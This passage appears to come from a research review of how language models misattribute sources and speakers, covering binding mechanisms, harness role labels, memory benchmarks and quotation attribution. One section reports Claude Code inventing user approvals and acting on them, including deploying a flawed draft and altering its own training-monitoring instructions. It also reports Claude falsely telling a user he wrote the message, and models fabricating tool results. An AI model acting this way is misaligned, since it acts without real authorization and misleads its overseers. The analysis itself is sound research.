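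However, the classifier's task was to detect whether a document had been in the training data, not which source the model used. Yu and colleagues stress this limit. A model can draw on a document in its context even if it has seen that document before, and an unfamiliar document can prompt it to recall something similar from training. The method therefore cannot establish the source of any particular answer.

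Even the labels for training data are doubtful. The passages labelled as seen came from Wikipedia before March 2017, and those labelled as unseen came from after February 2018. The models date from 2024 and may well have trained on much of the later text. If so, the classifier may partly be distinguishing older text from newer text. Yu and colleagues matched passages by topic and found that the AUC changed by at most 0.06, but this does not rule out an effect of date.

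On another benchmark, MIMIR, the method did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.48 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues blame the benchmark for confounding a document's presence in the training data with the collection it came from. This explanation is unconvincing, because a difference in origin would normally make documents in the training data easier to separate from the others.

The likelihood baselines were also weak. The logit lens, a standard technique that converts the activations of intermediate layers into predictions of the next word, had an average AUC of 0.86, against 0.84 for the new method. This still supports the idea of an internal signal, since the logit lens reads activations too, but the learned direction seems less important. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) compared detectors based on activations with a strong combination of signals from the output.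 In one setting the activations detected errors well on their own but added little to the combination, while on multiple-choice questions they did add something. That work studied wrong answers, not wrong sources, but a claim that activations hold hidden information about sources needs the same comparison.

### Linking a statement to its speaker

When two people speak in a conversation, both remarks are in the context, so a model can't tell who said what by distinguishing context from memory. It has to link each remark to the right person. Researchers call this binding and have partly worked out how it happens.

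In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied short texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They found that a model gives each name and its country a shared internal tag, or binding ID. It adds one vector to the activations for the name and a matching vector to those for the country. To answer a question about Bob, it retrieves the country whose ID matches Bob's.

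Take a conversation in which Ana objects to the budget and Ben objects to the deadline. Call the ID vectors for the two names *n*₁ and *n*₂, and those for the two objections *a*₁ and *a*₂. If a user asks what Ben objected to, the model finds *n*₂ on Ben, looks for *a*₂, and answers "the deadline". Now suppose a researcher adds *a*₂ − *a*₁ to the activations for "budget" and subtracts it from those for "deadline":

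| Word | Original activation | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana + *n*₁ | Ana + *n*₁ |
| budget | budget + *a*₁ | budget + *a*₂ |
| Ben | Ben + *n*₂ | Ben + *n*₂ |
| deadline | deadline + *a*₂ | deadline + *a*₁ |

The model should now answer that Ben objected to the budget, although no word of the conversation has changed.

Feng and Steinhardt got this result with people and countries in LLaMA 30B, an early open model. Swapping the IDs of the countries reduced accuracy from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent. Swapping the IDs of the names as well restored it to at least 97 percent, since the two changes cancel out. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The example with Ana and Ben is a simplification, because the countries were single words and a remark in a real conversation is much longer.

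Later work found a more complicated process. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam". They separated three ways of finding an answer: by position in the list, by the word in the question, and by a direct pointer to the answer. In lists of 20 pairs, position worked well near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of the models' answers, and its signal spread to neighbouring pairs. The other two mechanisms usually made up for this, but the one that uses the word in the question weakened when the researchers put a lot of filler text between the pairs.

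This suggests how a model might credit a remark to whoever spoke just before or after the real speaker. The internal link itself would then be wrong, so the model might have no correct record to report.

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a grid in the activations, with one cell for each combination of entity and relation. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) found that a small group of attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) updates the links when the facts change. A model can handle only a limited number of links. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) found that this limit varied widely among the open models they tested, which had up to 12 billion parameters.

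### Information that is present but unused

A probe can find information that plays no part in the model's answer. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) demonstrated this in *Slot Machines* by giving lists of characters to Qwen3-32B, an open model. In a text such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", a probe can read both Bob's trait and Alice's from the activations for the words about Bob, which encode the two traits in different directions.

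To find out which of these the model uses, the researchers ran it on two versions of a list, one where Alice is tall and one where she is funny, and copied activations from one into the other. Copying the activations for Alice's own words changed the model's answers when it was asked whether anyone in the list was tall and when it had to name the tall character. Copying those for Bob's words had almost no effect on either answer, even though they also encode that Alice is tall. The model does use the information about Alice in Bob's words for another purpose, because changing it affected the answer to "Who came after Alice?"

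This shows a gap between what activations contain and what an answer draws on. It supports the view less than it may seem to, because the model could still answer correctly from Alice's own words, so the unused copy caused no error. The finding also makes probe results harder to interpret. If a model attributes Alice's remark to Bob and a probe finds the right speaker in the activations, the probe may have read a copy that the model never uses for such questions.

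Bogdan and Lindsey also examined conversations in which the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. The activations distinguished characters mentioned by the current speaker from those mentioned by the other party. Because this code depended on whose turn it was, a probe trained to recognise the user's characters during the user's turns might fail during the assistant's. This is the most direct evidence here that activations encode who said what in a chat. But the tests of what information the model uses involved lists from a single user, so it remains unclear whether these codes affect how the model attributes a remark.

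Other findings cast doubt on whether a model keeps a lasting record. According to *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), models reread a link from the original words when a question calls for it. Even at the words for one object, a probe read that object's colours only slightly better than another object's, and the advantage disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found no consistent summary of the current contents of several boxes in the activations of Llama 3.1 70B at the last token. If models work out who said what only when someone asks, a wrong answer may mean that the rereading went wrong.

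Feng and Steinhardt's experiment also counts somewhat against the view, at least for speakers. When they changed the internal link, the answer changed too, so the model was reporting the link it had. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that the role encoded in the activations followed a text's style more than its tag, so the internal record was itself often misleading.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models, and stronger models may work differently. Bogdan and Lindsey tested models on sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which push a model to store two links on one word. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were mostly right.

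### Changing which source the model follows

The best way to show that a model uses some piece of information is to change that information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, applied this method to the choice between context and parametric knowledge. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a false statement, such as that Paris is in England, instructed it either to rely on the statement or to ignore it, and asked where Paris is. After some training on this task, the model got both versions of a question right 95 percent of the time, whereas a model that always followed or always ignored the statement would score zero.

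The researchers then looked for a single direction in the activations that carried the choice. They found one at layer 16 of 32. If *u* is a vector of length 1 in that direction, they replaced the activation *h* at the last token with

*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u* + *c* × *u*

The middle term removes *h*'s component in that direction, and the last term sets it to a chosen value *c*. The model tended to follow the statement when *c* was 6 and to answer from memory when it was −6. With no instruction in the prompt, this switch produced the right pair of answers 83 percent of the time. It scored 73 percent on the ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had not had the extra training. Minder and colleagues found similar switches in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

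The choice of source also seems to come before the answer. Copying attention outputs at layers 12 to 16 from a prompt with the opposite instruction reversed the model's choice, but the answer from the context became likely only after about layer 24. This fits with 2025 work by Zhao and others, as summarised by Brink and colleagues, which found that facts from the context and from memory travelled through largely separate attention circuits.

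These experiments show, as the probes could not, that a model has an internal variable that helps determine which source it follows. A classifier could find information about the source even if the model made no use of it. This variable affects whether the model answers "England" or "France", but the experiments did not test whether the model could tell a user which source it had used.

A direct test would set the switch, let the model answer, and then ask it where the answer came from. The test would work best with a statement that agrees with the model's memory, so that the answer itself did not reveal its source. If the model's account changed with the switch, its reports would draw on the internal signal. If the account stayed the same while a probe tracked the change, that would be strong evidence that the model registers the source but does not report it.

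## The view that the fault lies in the software around the model

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the labels and knew exactly what text the model received. In a product, the software around the model (the harness) applies the labels. If it loses or misstates a source, the model can read its context correctly and still be wrong about who said what.

### What the "user" role contains

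This view has some support even when the software works as intended. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude's API has no separate role for tools and puts a tool's result inside a user message, in a block marked as a tool result. *Reading a Claude Code session, line by line* explains that the software sends the result in the user's place because the conversation has to alternate between user and assistant, and the model can't supply the result itself.

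Most "user" messages in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, come from software. *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) counted 17,305 log entries with the user role in 88 Claude Code conversations. Of these, 15,009 contained a tool result or template text. A person might have typed the other 13.3 percent. Logs from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keep tool results separate from the user's messages.

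A model that took "user" to mean "the person typed this" would have been wrong about more than six in seven of those entries. It can avoid some of these errors because tool results have their own marker. Still, the role alone is poor evidence of who wrote something, so a model has good reason to look at the content instead. The message format may therefore encourage the habit of judging by style and plausibility. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes how developers can send some notices under the system role with Opus 4.8.

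Search results can cause the same confusion. One user of a search assistant running Claude 3.7 complained that after looking something up, the assistant kept insisting that the user was "showing" it the information. It seemed to treat the same files as a new upload from the user with every message. If the software attached the search results to the user's messages, Claude was describing its context accurately. Only a log of what the model received could confirm this, but the problem had gone away for a while and then come back, which suggests a change in the software or a switch of model.

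### The Claude Code reports

In January 2026, the programmer Gareth Dwyer reported a stranger failure in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026), which describes two of his own sessions. In one, he asked Claude Code to preview a draft article and list its five worst errors. It found five bad typos and then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the draft with the typos. When he asked about this, it told him that he had written the message.

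In the other session, Claude had failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again for the missing routes. It then answered its own question as if it were the user, saying that the results were enough, thanking Claude and promising to check the remaining routes by hand.

Dwyer (2026) collected more cases in April in *Claude mixes up who said what*. A Reddit user reported that Claude had written "Tear down the H100 too", an instruction to shut down an expensive AI processor, and then claimed the user had said it. In another case, Claude asked whether to commit its progress (save the changes to the project's history) and treated its own reply as the user's approval.

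Dwyer blamed the harness, which he thought was labelling Claude's internal reasoning as messages from the user. That would explain why Claude was so confident that he had sent them. After the article spread widely, he added that readers had seen similar behaviour in other interfaces and models, including on ChatGPT's website. It often seemed to happen as a conversation approached the limit of the context window, the most text a model can take in at once.

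On the forum LessWrong, *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* describes sessions in which Claude monitored the training of other models. Between checks, it sometimes wrote itself a message that began with "Human:" and then acted on it. Some of these messages were instructions to change how it monitored the training, and Claude followed them. The post's author saw this with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

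### Two explanations and the log that would separate them

Suppose the harness mislabelled a message in the typo case. Claude lists the typos, then writes in its reasoning that they are intentional and that the article should go out. The harness saves this text under the user role, so in the next call to the model, the user appears to have ordered the deployment. Claude obeys, and when the real user objects, it accurately reports what its context contains.

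Alternatively, Claude may have written the user's turn itself. After listing the typos, it should produce a token that ends its turn, so that the software stops and waits for the user. Instead it continues with what a user might say next, as its initial training on human text taught it. The harness correctly labels the whole passage as Claude's. Claude then makes a separate mistake by taking its own sentence for the user's. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that the role a model perceives follows a text's style, which would explain this second mistake, since the sentence sounds like a user.

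The wording of the messages suggests that Claude wrote the user's turn. A model rarely thanks itself or promises to check a travel site by hand in its reasoning. Another sign is that some messages start with "Human:", which opened the user's turn in an older prompt format that Anthropic documented. Claude may have learned the pattern from text in that format. Current software would not necessarily stop and wait when Claude writes the word as ordinary text.

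The errors are also rare. Dwyer saw several in one day and then none for months, which would be odd if the harness mislabelled reasoning on every turn. But a fault that depended on unusual timing could be that rare, and some of the incidents do involve badly timed events. In a reply to the LessWrong post, a user describes Claude asking whether to commit some changes. A notice then arrived that a background agent had finished, and the next line read "Yes, please commit", which the user had not typed.

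Both explanations could be partly right about that case. A harness might deliver the notice in a user message, where the user's answer to Claude's question would normally appear. The model might then make up the missing answer. When the user objected, Claude replied that the message had only appeared to come from the user and that it would disregard the message, so it did not always insist on the wrong source.

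To tell the explanations apart, an investigator would need the exact text the harness sent to the model each time and the model's raw output.

| What went wrong | Where the sentence first appears | Its role the next time the harness calls the model |
|---|---|---|
| The harness mislabelled Claude's words | Claude's raw output | User |
| Claude wrote the user's turn | Claude's raw output | Assistant |
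| The harness inserted a message of its own | The text sent to Claude, but no earlier output or typed message | User |

The public reports rest mainly on screenshots and saved transcripts, which can't show whether the model or the software around it is at fault. A transcript may leave out text that the harness added, and Claude Code transcripts label tool results as "user". Even the raw output would need to include the invisible tokens that mark turns, which would show whether Claude tried to open a new user turn or wrote one as ordinary text.

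The link between these errors and long conversations doesn't show which explanation is right either. A model might lose track of roles as its context fills up. But near the context limit, the harness also replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, a step known as compaction. According to *Claude Code Transcript Format*, the segment that follows opens with a message in the user role. This could plausibly lead Claude to credit the user with things it said itself, though none of the reports traces an incident to this.

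Long conversations also have more turns in which an error can occur. If the chance of an invented message were one in 1,000 on every turn, a conversation of 20 turns would have a 2 percent chance of containing at least one, and a conversation of 500 turns would have a 39 percent chance. Users would then notice the problem mostly in long conversations, even though the risk per turn stayed the same.

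### What the companies have said

The clearest confirmation that both kinds of fault occur comes from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. In May 2026 a user of Opus 4.7 in Cursor posted *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* on the company's forum. After the agent offered several options, a message that the user had not sent appeared, with a date and time, and chose option B. Other messages told the agent that its last reply had been interrupted and that it should continue.

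Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs. Their software was adding the message about an interruption even when the reply was complete. The model was also repeating the tags that mark a user's message in the prompt, and because the software did not neutralise these tags, the output could look like a real message. Together, the bugs caused a loop that used up part of the customer's usage allowance. In a later reply, staff said the false interruptions had become much less common, but they were still tracking the invented user messages.

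In *Raw xml pre-filled message after /loop*, another Cursor user found an internal notification in the box where users type. Staff replied that the software was supposed to handle it in the background. If the user had pressed Enter, the model would presumably have received the notification as the user's own words. No model could have identified its true source from the message's role alone.

Anthropic has also fixed some faults of this kind in Claude Code. According to its June 2026 release notes, the software had been treating messages from scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic messages from other programs) as keyboard input. After the fix, these messages could no longer approve a pending action in auto mode. *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026) lists related changes, including one that stops messages passed between sessions from carrying the user's authority.

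The closest thing to an official explanation of the invented approvals is one line in Anthropic's release notes from early July. Anthropic wrote that notices about background tasks now include a statement that no human input has occurred, which prevents Claude from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". This fits the case in which a notice arrived just before an approval that nobody had typed. Anthropic didn't specify in that line whether the model or the software produced the approvals.

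*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic's post-mortem from April, describes a software fault that looked like a weakness in the model. Users had complained that Claude was getting worse, and Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in its products. One change was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. Claude then kept working with less and less record of why it had made its choices, and it seemed forgetful and repetitive.

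The post-mortem doesn't mention the reports of misattributed messages, however, and the three changes it describes can't explain all of them. The earliest change took effect on 4 March, five weeks after Dwyer published his first account. The bug that deleted reasoning affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 but not Opus 4.7, even though Opus 4.7 also invented user messages.

Anthropic does publish figures on a related problem. Mashable (2026) quotes the company as saying that Opus 4.7 brought moderate improvements in "rates of hallucinated input". *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results for another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports on input hallucination using prompts that call for a tool the model doesn't have or refer to a missing attachment. Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything on 84.8 percent of the prompts about missing tools, compared with 26.0 percent for Opus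 4.6. These figures don't measure how often models invent user messages, but the earlier models often made up both a tool call and its result, which shows that models can write the other side of an exchange by themselves.

*Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) summarises user reports of a similar problem when Claude Code runs several tools at once and cancels some of them. The model sometimes invented the missing results and, in one report, an instruction from the user. Some users said the made-up results stopped when they switched back to Opus 4.7. If so, the harness caused the results to be missing, but the model affected whether they were invented. This evidence is second-hand, and the page's author sells a handbook about such failures.

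### Memory systems built for one user

Software can also lose a speaker's identity when it stores a conversation. Many agents have a memory system that extracts facts from past messages, saves them and looks some of them up when the user asks a question. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such systems handle group conversations.

They describe each message as a combination (*a*, *t*, *c*) of author, time and content. When one user talks to one agent, the author is easy to infer, so a memory system loses little by dropping *a*. In a group, the right answer can depend on the author of a message and on who is asking:

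answer = *f*(question, asker, memory)

Most memory systems use a person's ID only to decide which store to open, and treat everything in that store as about one user. Suppose Ana says she wants to launch a product in May, and Ben later says he wants June. A system built for one user would treat this as a change of mind and replace May with June. If Ana then asked which month she had preferred, she would get Ben's answer.

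Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to generate about 120,000 workplace messages in four fields, including healthcare and finance. The simulated employees had different roles and ways of speaking, and they sometimes disagreed or reversed decisions. The memory systems used GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, to process the messages. GPT-5 then answered questions using what each system retrieved, and also graded the answers.

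The table gives results for two memory systems, Hindsight (the best system overall) and Mem0, and for BM25, a decades-old keyword search method. BM25 ranks messages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight.

| Question type | What the system has to do | Hindsight | BM25 | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop reasoning | Connect facts from distant messages | 42.3% | 40.1% | 22.0% |
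| Knowledge update | Follow a decision that changed | 17.8% | 25.2% | 4.7% |
| Term ambiguity | Match the asker's terms to those of another role | 37.7% | 14.2% | 11.3% |
| User-implicit reasoning | Work out whom "I" and "my" refer to | 40.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Temporal reasoning | Use dates and the order of events | 54.9% | 54.9% | 16.7% |
| Abstention | Decline when the answer isn't in the conversation | 77.1% | 78.0% | 82.6% |
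| Average | | 46.0% | 43.2% | 25.7% |

Keyword search beat four of the five agent memory systems on average, even though it doesn't interpret the messages in advance. The exception, Hindsight, has a small lead that comes mostly from term ambiguity, where notes that restate what people said in other words help. Yang and colleagues explain Hindsight's low score on knowledge updates by suggesting that those notes may also preserve old decisions. Mem0's high score on abstention is less impressive than it looks, because a system that stores little will often find no answer.

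These scores do not estimate accuracy in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that a baseline system failed, and made a question harder whenever the baseline answered it correctly. The baseline also retrieved messages, so this selection probably disadvantaged keyword search at least as much as the memory systems, which makes BM25's result more striking.

Most errors arose before GPT-5 began its answer. For 41 to 79 percent of questions, excluding the abstention questions, the systems failed to retrieve the message that held the answer. For another 7 to 24 percent, GPT-5 received the message and still answered wrongly. Term ambiguity was the exception, with accuracy mostly below 40 percent even when the system had retrieved the right message.

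This supports the view that the software loses information the model needs, but it is weaker evidence about attribution. A system that can't find a message has lost its content as well as its source, so many of these failures are about item accuracy, not source accuracy. The benchmark does not count how often a system credited one person with another's statement. Overwriting is also not the only problem. Yang and colleagues say Mem0 scored 4.7 percent on knowledge updates because it did the opposite and kept outdated statements alongside the new ones.

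BM25 searches the original messages, so it doesn't lose track of who spoke by rewriting what they said, but it failed on more than half the questions. The memory systems' losses also came partly from GPT-4o mini, which did the extracting and summarising. A stronger model in that role might have preserved more speakers' identities with no other change to the software.

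## Whether models can tell speakers apart in a written conversation

Giving a model a complete transcript with the right name at the start of every line is a good way to test the three views of misattribution. If software causes most of the errors, the model should make almost none with this transcript. Any that remain must come from the model itself, which may be choosing the most plausible speaker over the labeled one or misreporting a speaker it has registered correctly.

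Few experiments match this description exactly. Many use texts with some speaker labels missing, or test something harder than naming the speaker. They still show how well models infer who is speaking and how much a label helps.

### Quotations in novels

Novelists name some speakers and leave readers to work out others. Researchers sort quotations into three types, and a scene from *Pride and Prejudice* has one of each. An explicit quotation names its speaker, as when Mrs. Bennet tells her husband to visit Mr. Bingley and the narrator adds "said Mrs. Bennet". An anaphoric quotation has a speech verb but identifies the speaker by a pronoun or common noun instead of a name, as in "'Tis an etiquette I despise," said he. An implicit quotation doesn't mention who is talking. Mr. Bennet's refusal, which begins "No, no", is implicit, and readers know it is his because he is answering his wife.

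The main test is the Project Dialogism Novel Corpus, in which annotators marked the speakers of 37,131 quotations in 28 English novels. In *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B long passages with numbered quotations and a list of the characters, and asked it to name the speaker of each quotation. It was right 90.6 percent of the time in 22 of the novels and 88.5 percent in the other six. ChatGPT had scored 71 percent on the same 22 novels in an earlier test that asked about one quotation at a time.

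A model may already know from training who says what in a famous novel. To test whether a model relies on this memory, Michel and colleagues replaced the speaker's name in a passage with one that doesn't occur in the book, and told the model the title and author. A model that reads the passage should give the new name, and one that relies on memory should give the old one. Llama's accuracy was higher on novels where it more often gave the new name (a rank correlation of 0.52), but was almost unrelated to how often it gave the old name (0.09). Explicit quotations were a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.34 between accuracy and how often it gave the old name.

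The model could also have seen the annotators' answers, though its accuracy was only slightly lower on the six later novels, whose annotations came out in June 2023, after Llama's training data ended. On a novel published after that date, it scored 97.9 percent, and the larger Llama 3 70B made 3 errors in 1,442 quotations. This novel was probably easy, since BookNLP+, an older specialised system, scored 98.5 percent on it, compared with about 79 percent on the corpus.

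In August 2026, Michel, Attali and Epure got better results in *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* with a much smaller model trained only to identify who speaks each quotation. The model is an encoder, which processes text but doesn't generate any. It computes a vector for each quotation and each nearby mention of a character, scores every pairing of a quotation with a mention, and picks the highest-scoring mention as the speaker. It processes all the quotations in a passage together. The researchers tested it only on novels they had kept out of its training data.

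| System | Explicit | Anaphoric | Implicit | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookNLP+ | 98.6% | 70.2% | 66.4% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.9% | 93.1% | 81.8% | 89.8% |
| Specialised encoder (2026) | 99.3% | 95.5% | 89.3% | 94.5% |

Implicit quotations are the hardest for all three systems, which is consistent with most errors coming from a lack of evidence. More context also helped the encoder, whose score rose from 92.7 percent with 500-token passages to 94.5 percent with 2,000-token passages.

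Surprisingly, Llama scored only 94.9 percent on explicit quotations, where the narrator names the speaker. Both specialised systems did better. On the new novel, Llama did slightly worse on explicit quotations than on the rest (97.5 percent against 98.4). It may have lost its place in the numbered list and assigned some quotations to the speaker of a neighbouring one. It is less likely that Llama chose a more plausible speaker over the one named, because characters in novels mostly say things that suit them.

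Character names may help models for reasons other than marking who is speaking. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) cites research in which models became less accurate about the roles in a conversation when the researchers anonymized the characters. This could happen if models draw on associations with names, but "Elizabeth" may also be easier to keep track of than "Speaker 3".

### Transcripts with a label on every line

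*M3-SLU* (Kwon, Kang and colleagues, 2025) includes two tasks built from recordings of dinner parties, business meetings, the sitcom *Friends* and conversations between two people. In the first, the model has to give a detail that somebody mentioned, such as an object or a place. In the second, it has to judge whether the person who made one remark also made another. The benchmark is meant for speech models, but the researchers also tested text models on perfect transcripts divided by speaker. Llama 3.1 8B scored 95.8 percent on the detail questions and 57.9 percent on the same-speaker questions, where guessing would score about 50 percent. Mistral 7B scored 87.2 and 54.1 percent.

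Kwon and colleagues conclude that models can follow what people said but not who said it. The gap is striking, but the two tasks differ in other ways. A model can answer some of the questions about what was said without distinguishing the speakers. To answer the questions about who said it, a model has to find two remarks from their descriptions and then compare their speaker labels, and it may fail at either step. Some of the questions may also be ambiguous, and it is hard to say how many without a human score.

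More than half of the same-speaker questions concern conversations between two people, so the number of speakers doesn't explain the low scores. Model size seems to matter more. On the same error-filled automatic transcripts, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.9 percent and its 24-billion-parameter model scored 65.4 percent.

A stronger model does far better on a different test. For *MP-Bench*, Shih, Kuan and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which three people argue about a quiz question in front of an AI assistant. In the text version, labels such as "Speaker 1" showed which lines came from the same person. The model had to work out each speaker's name from the conversation and then answer questions about who had said what. When the answer was a speaker's name, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 93.9 percent of the time with the labels, 27.3 percent without them, and 78.3 percent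 from the audio alone. Random guessing would score 33.3 percent.

The contrast between 93.9 and 27.3 arises partly because Shih and colleagues kept only questions that a language model answered correctly with information about the speakers and wrongly without it. Still, Gemini clearly uses written labels well when it needs them, and better than it uses voices.

*Voices as Handles* (Xu, Zheng and Harwath, 2026) introduces SpeakerBind, a benchmark in which the topic of a remark gives little help in identifying the speaker. Several users talk separately to one shared assistant, and the transcript interleaves their sessions. The users discuss the same subjects but report different facts, so a question such as "What hobbies did I practice?" has a different answer for each user. The transcripts average 138 to 187 turns, depending on the task. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, answered 71.9 percent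 of the questions correctly with perfect speaker labels and 24.2 percent without labels.

Even with the labels, the model correctly answered only 56.9 percent of the questions that ask for a full list, compared with about 80 percent of those about how a user's situation changed over time. Missing one item makes the whole list wrong, so a model that finds each item in a three-item list 83 percent of the time would get the full list right only 57 percent of the time. Some of these errors are therefore probably omissions rather than misattributions.

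The same researchers ran Qwen on the same-speaker questions from M3-SLU, where perfect speaker labels raised its score from 53.4 to 65.3 percent. Labeling every line is therefore not enough to make a small model reliable. These tests don't compare lines that suit their speakers with lines that don't, so they can't show whether plausibility misled the model.

### Speakers in summaries

To summarise a conversation, a model also has to replace "I" and "you" with the right people. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B summarise 192 chats between a human and an AI assistant, each with 4 to 20 turns. Annotators then checked the summaries for ten kinds of error, including speaker misattribution, such as writing that the assistant called a recipe delicious when the human did.

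The annotators found misattributed speakers or turns in the wrong order in 24 percent of the summaries, so at most 24 percent misattributed a speaker. The rate per sentence would be much lower, since the average summary has four or five sentences and usually only one sentence in an affected summary names the wrong speaker. The conditions were easy, though, because the chats were short and had two speakers and a label on every turn.

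Ramnath and colleagues also tested whether models could spot the errors. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on summaries with and without the error, so random guessing scores 50 percent. On speaker misattribution, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72.9 percent and GPT-5 70.8 percent. A second model checking the summary would therefore miss many of these errors or raise many false alarms.

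Meetings are harder to summarise, but the evidence on them is older. Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues (2024), in *What's under the hood*, had annotators examine summaries of 35 meetings by five models. They counted a "wrong reference" when a summary credited a statement or action to the wrong participant or left the participant out. For the two GPT-type models, GPT-3.5 and Zephyr 7B, these errors were most strongly associated with the false starts and filler words of spoken language. They had no notable association with how hard it was to keep the speakers and their roles apart. This suggests that messy text contributed more to the errors than the difficulty of telling speakers apart, though the sample is small.

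Automatic scores may miss such errors. One score that Kirstein and colleagues tested measures how predictable a summary is to GPT-2, an early language model, and it tended to favour summaries with wrong references.

When a language model misidentified speakers in local government meetings, it mostly confused real participants, an error memory researchers call source confusion, rather than inventing people. For *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026), a research assistant and a language model each tried to name 1,300 speakers. About 78 percent of the surnames the model gave matched the assistant's. In one class of disagreements, 86 percent of the model's names appeared elsewhere in the transcript.

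### More speakers

There is little direct evidence that errors increase with the number of speakers, though one would expect them to. Shih and colleagues limited their conversations to four participants because they thought larger groups would cause long-context memory failures that would confound the results, but they did not measure this effect. The SpeakerBind histories have 2 to 10 users, but the published scores combine all group sizes.

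Any such measurement would have to allow for guessing. Suppose a model knows the speaker of 60 percent of the lines and picks at random for the rest. By the formula for source guessing, its accuracy is

0.6 + 0.4 × (1 / number of speakers)

If a model knows who spoke 60 percent of the time and otherwise guesses at random among the speakers, its accuracy will be 80 percent with two speakers, 70 percent with four and 64 percent with ten. That is a fall of 16 points even though the model is just as good at tracking speakers. Tracking itself may also get worse as speakers are added, because in the experiments on how models link names to facts, the signal for an item's position blurred in the middle of long lists.

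### Who is being spoken to

A transcript normally names the speaker of a line but not the addressee, the person being spoken to. A model has to infer the addressee from what people say, and sometimes from where they look. An assistant in a group chat must do this to know when to answer.

*An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue* (Inoue, Lala and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could tell who was being addressed in 387 turns from three-person discussions in Japanese. In 75 of the turns, the speaker was addressing a particular person, and the right answer for the rest was "no one". GPT-4o was right 80.9 percent of the time, but a program that always answered "no one" would have been right 80.6 percent of the time.

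GPT-4o was much less accurate on the 75 turns with an addressee than it was overall. It identified 9 of the addressees correctly, named the wrong person for 6 turns and answered "no one" for the other 60. In one case, a speaker tried to recall a district of Osaka, a listener suggested "Tennoji?", and the speaker replied that it was Namba. GPT-4o answered "no one", although the reply was addressed to that listener. It was given only five earlier turns as context. When the researchers added estimates of where the speaker was looking, GPT-4o identified 12 of the 75 addressees but made more false identifications, and its overall accuracy fell to 75.2 percent.

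Later models look better, although the tests differed. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models and people identified the addressee of 347 utterances from four-person meetings. The addressee could be one participant, the group or no one in particular. People were right 66.6 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 61.4 percent, whereas always answering "the group" would have scored 28.4 percent. The people were not native speakers of English and had to answer as the meeting progressed, so others might do better.

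Gemini had the video and audio as well as the transcript, but barely used them. It scored 59.6 percent with the transcript alone, and 38.3 percent with the video and audio but without the earlier conversation.

The task is hard partly because the right answer is often unclear. Fukuda and colleagues report that the trained annotators who labelled these meetings agreed with each other only moderately, even though they could consult the whole conversation. The models also had different biases. GPT-4o rarely named anyone, while Qwen3 32B often named one person when the speaker was addressing the group.

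In the newest study, *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn*, Jin, Yen and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify everyone a line was meant for, using nearly 9,000 lines from Chinese television drama scripts. GPT-5 mini got the exact set of people right for 73.2 percent of the lines, and for 79.5 percent when the prompt also described the characters' relationships, such as parent and child. Relationships are especially useful when a character says "Dad" or "boss" instead of a name.

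Inferring the speaker from what is plausible is the right method here because no label identifies who is speaking. Training also helps. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 61.4 to 80.9 percent after Jin and colleagues trained it on the task, without any information about relationships.

A strong model has little trouble identifying the addressee when a clear rule determines it. In a game designed by Shih and colleagues, two teams each have a leader and a follower. A follower must reply when the other team's leader speaks and otherwise stay silent. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged whether it was its turn to reply 98.4 percent of the time with speaker labels and 49.2 percent without them, which is no better than chance. Addressees are harder to identify than speakers mainly because an ordinary transcript leaves out some of the evidence.

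### What a speaker claims and what is true

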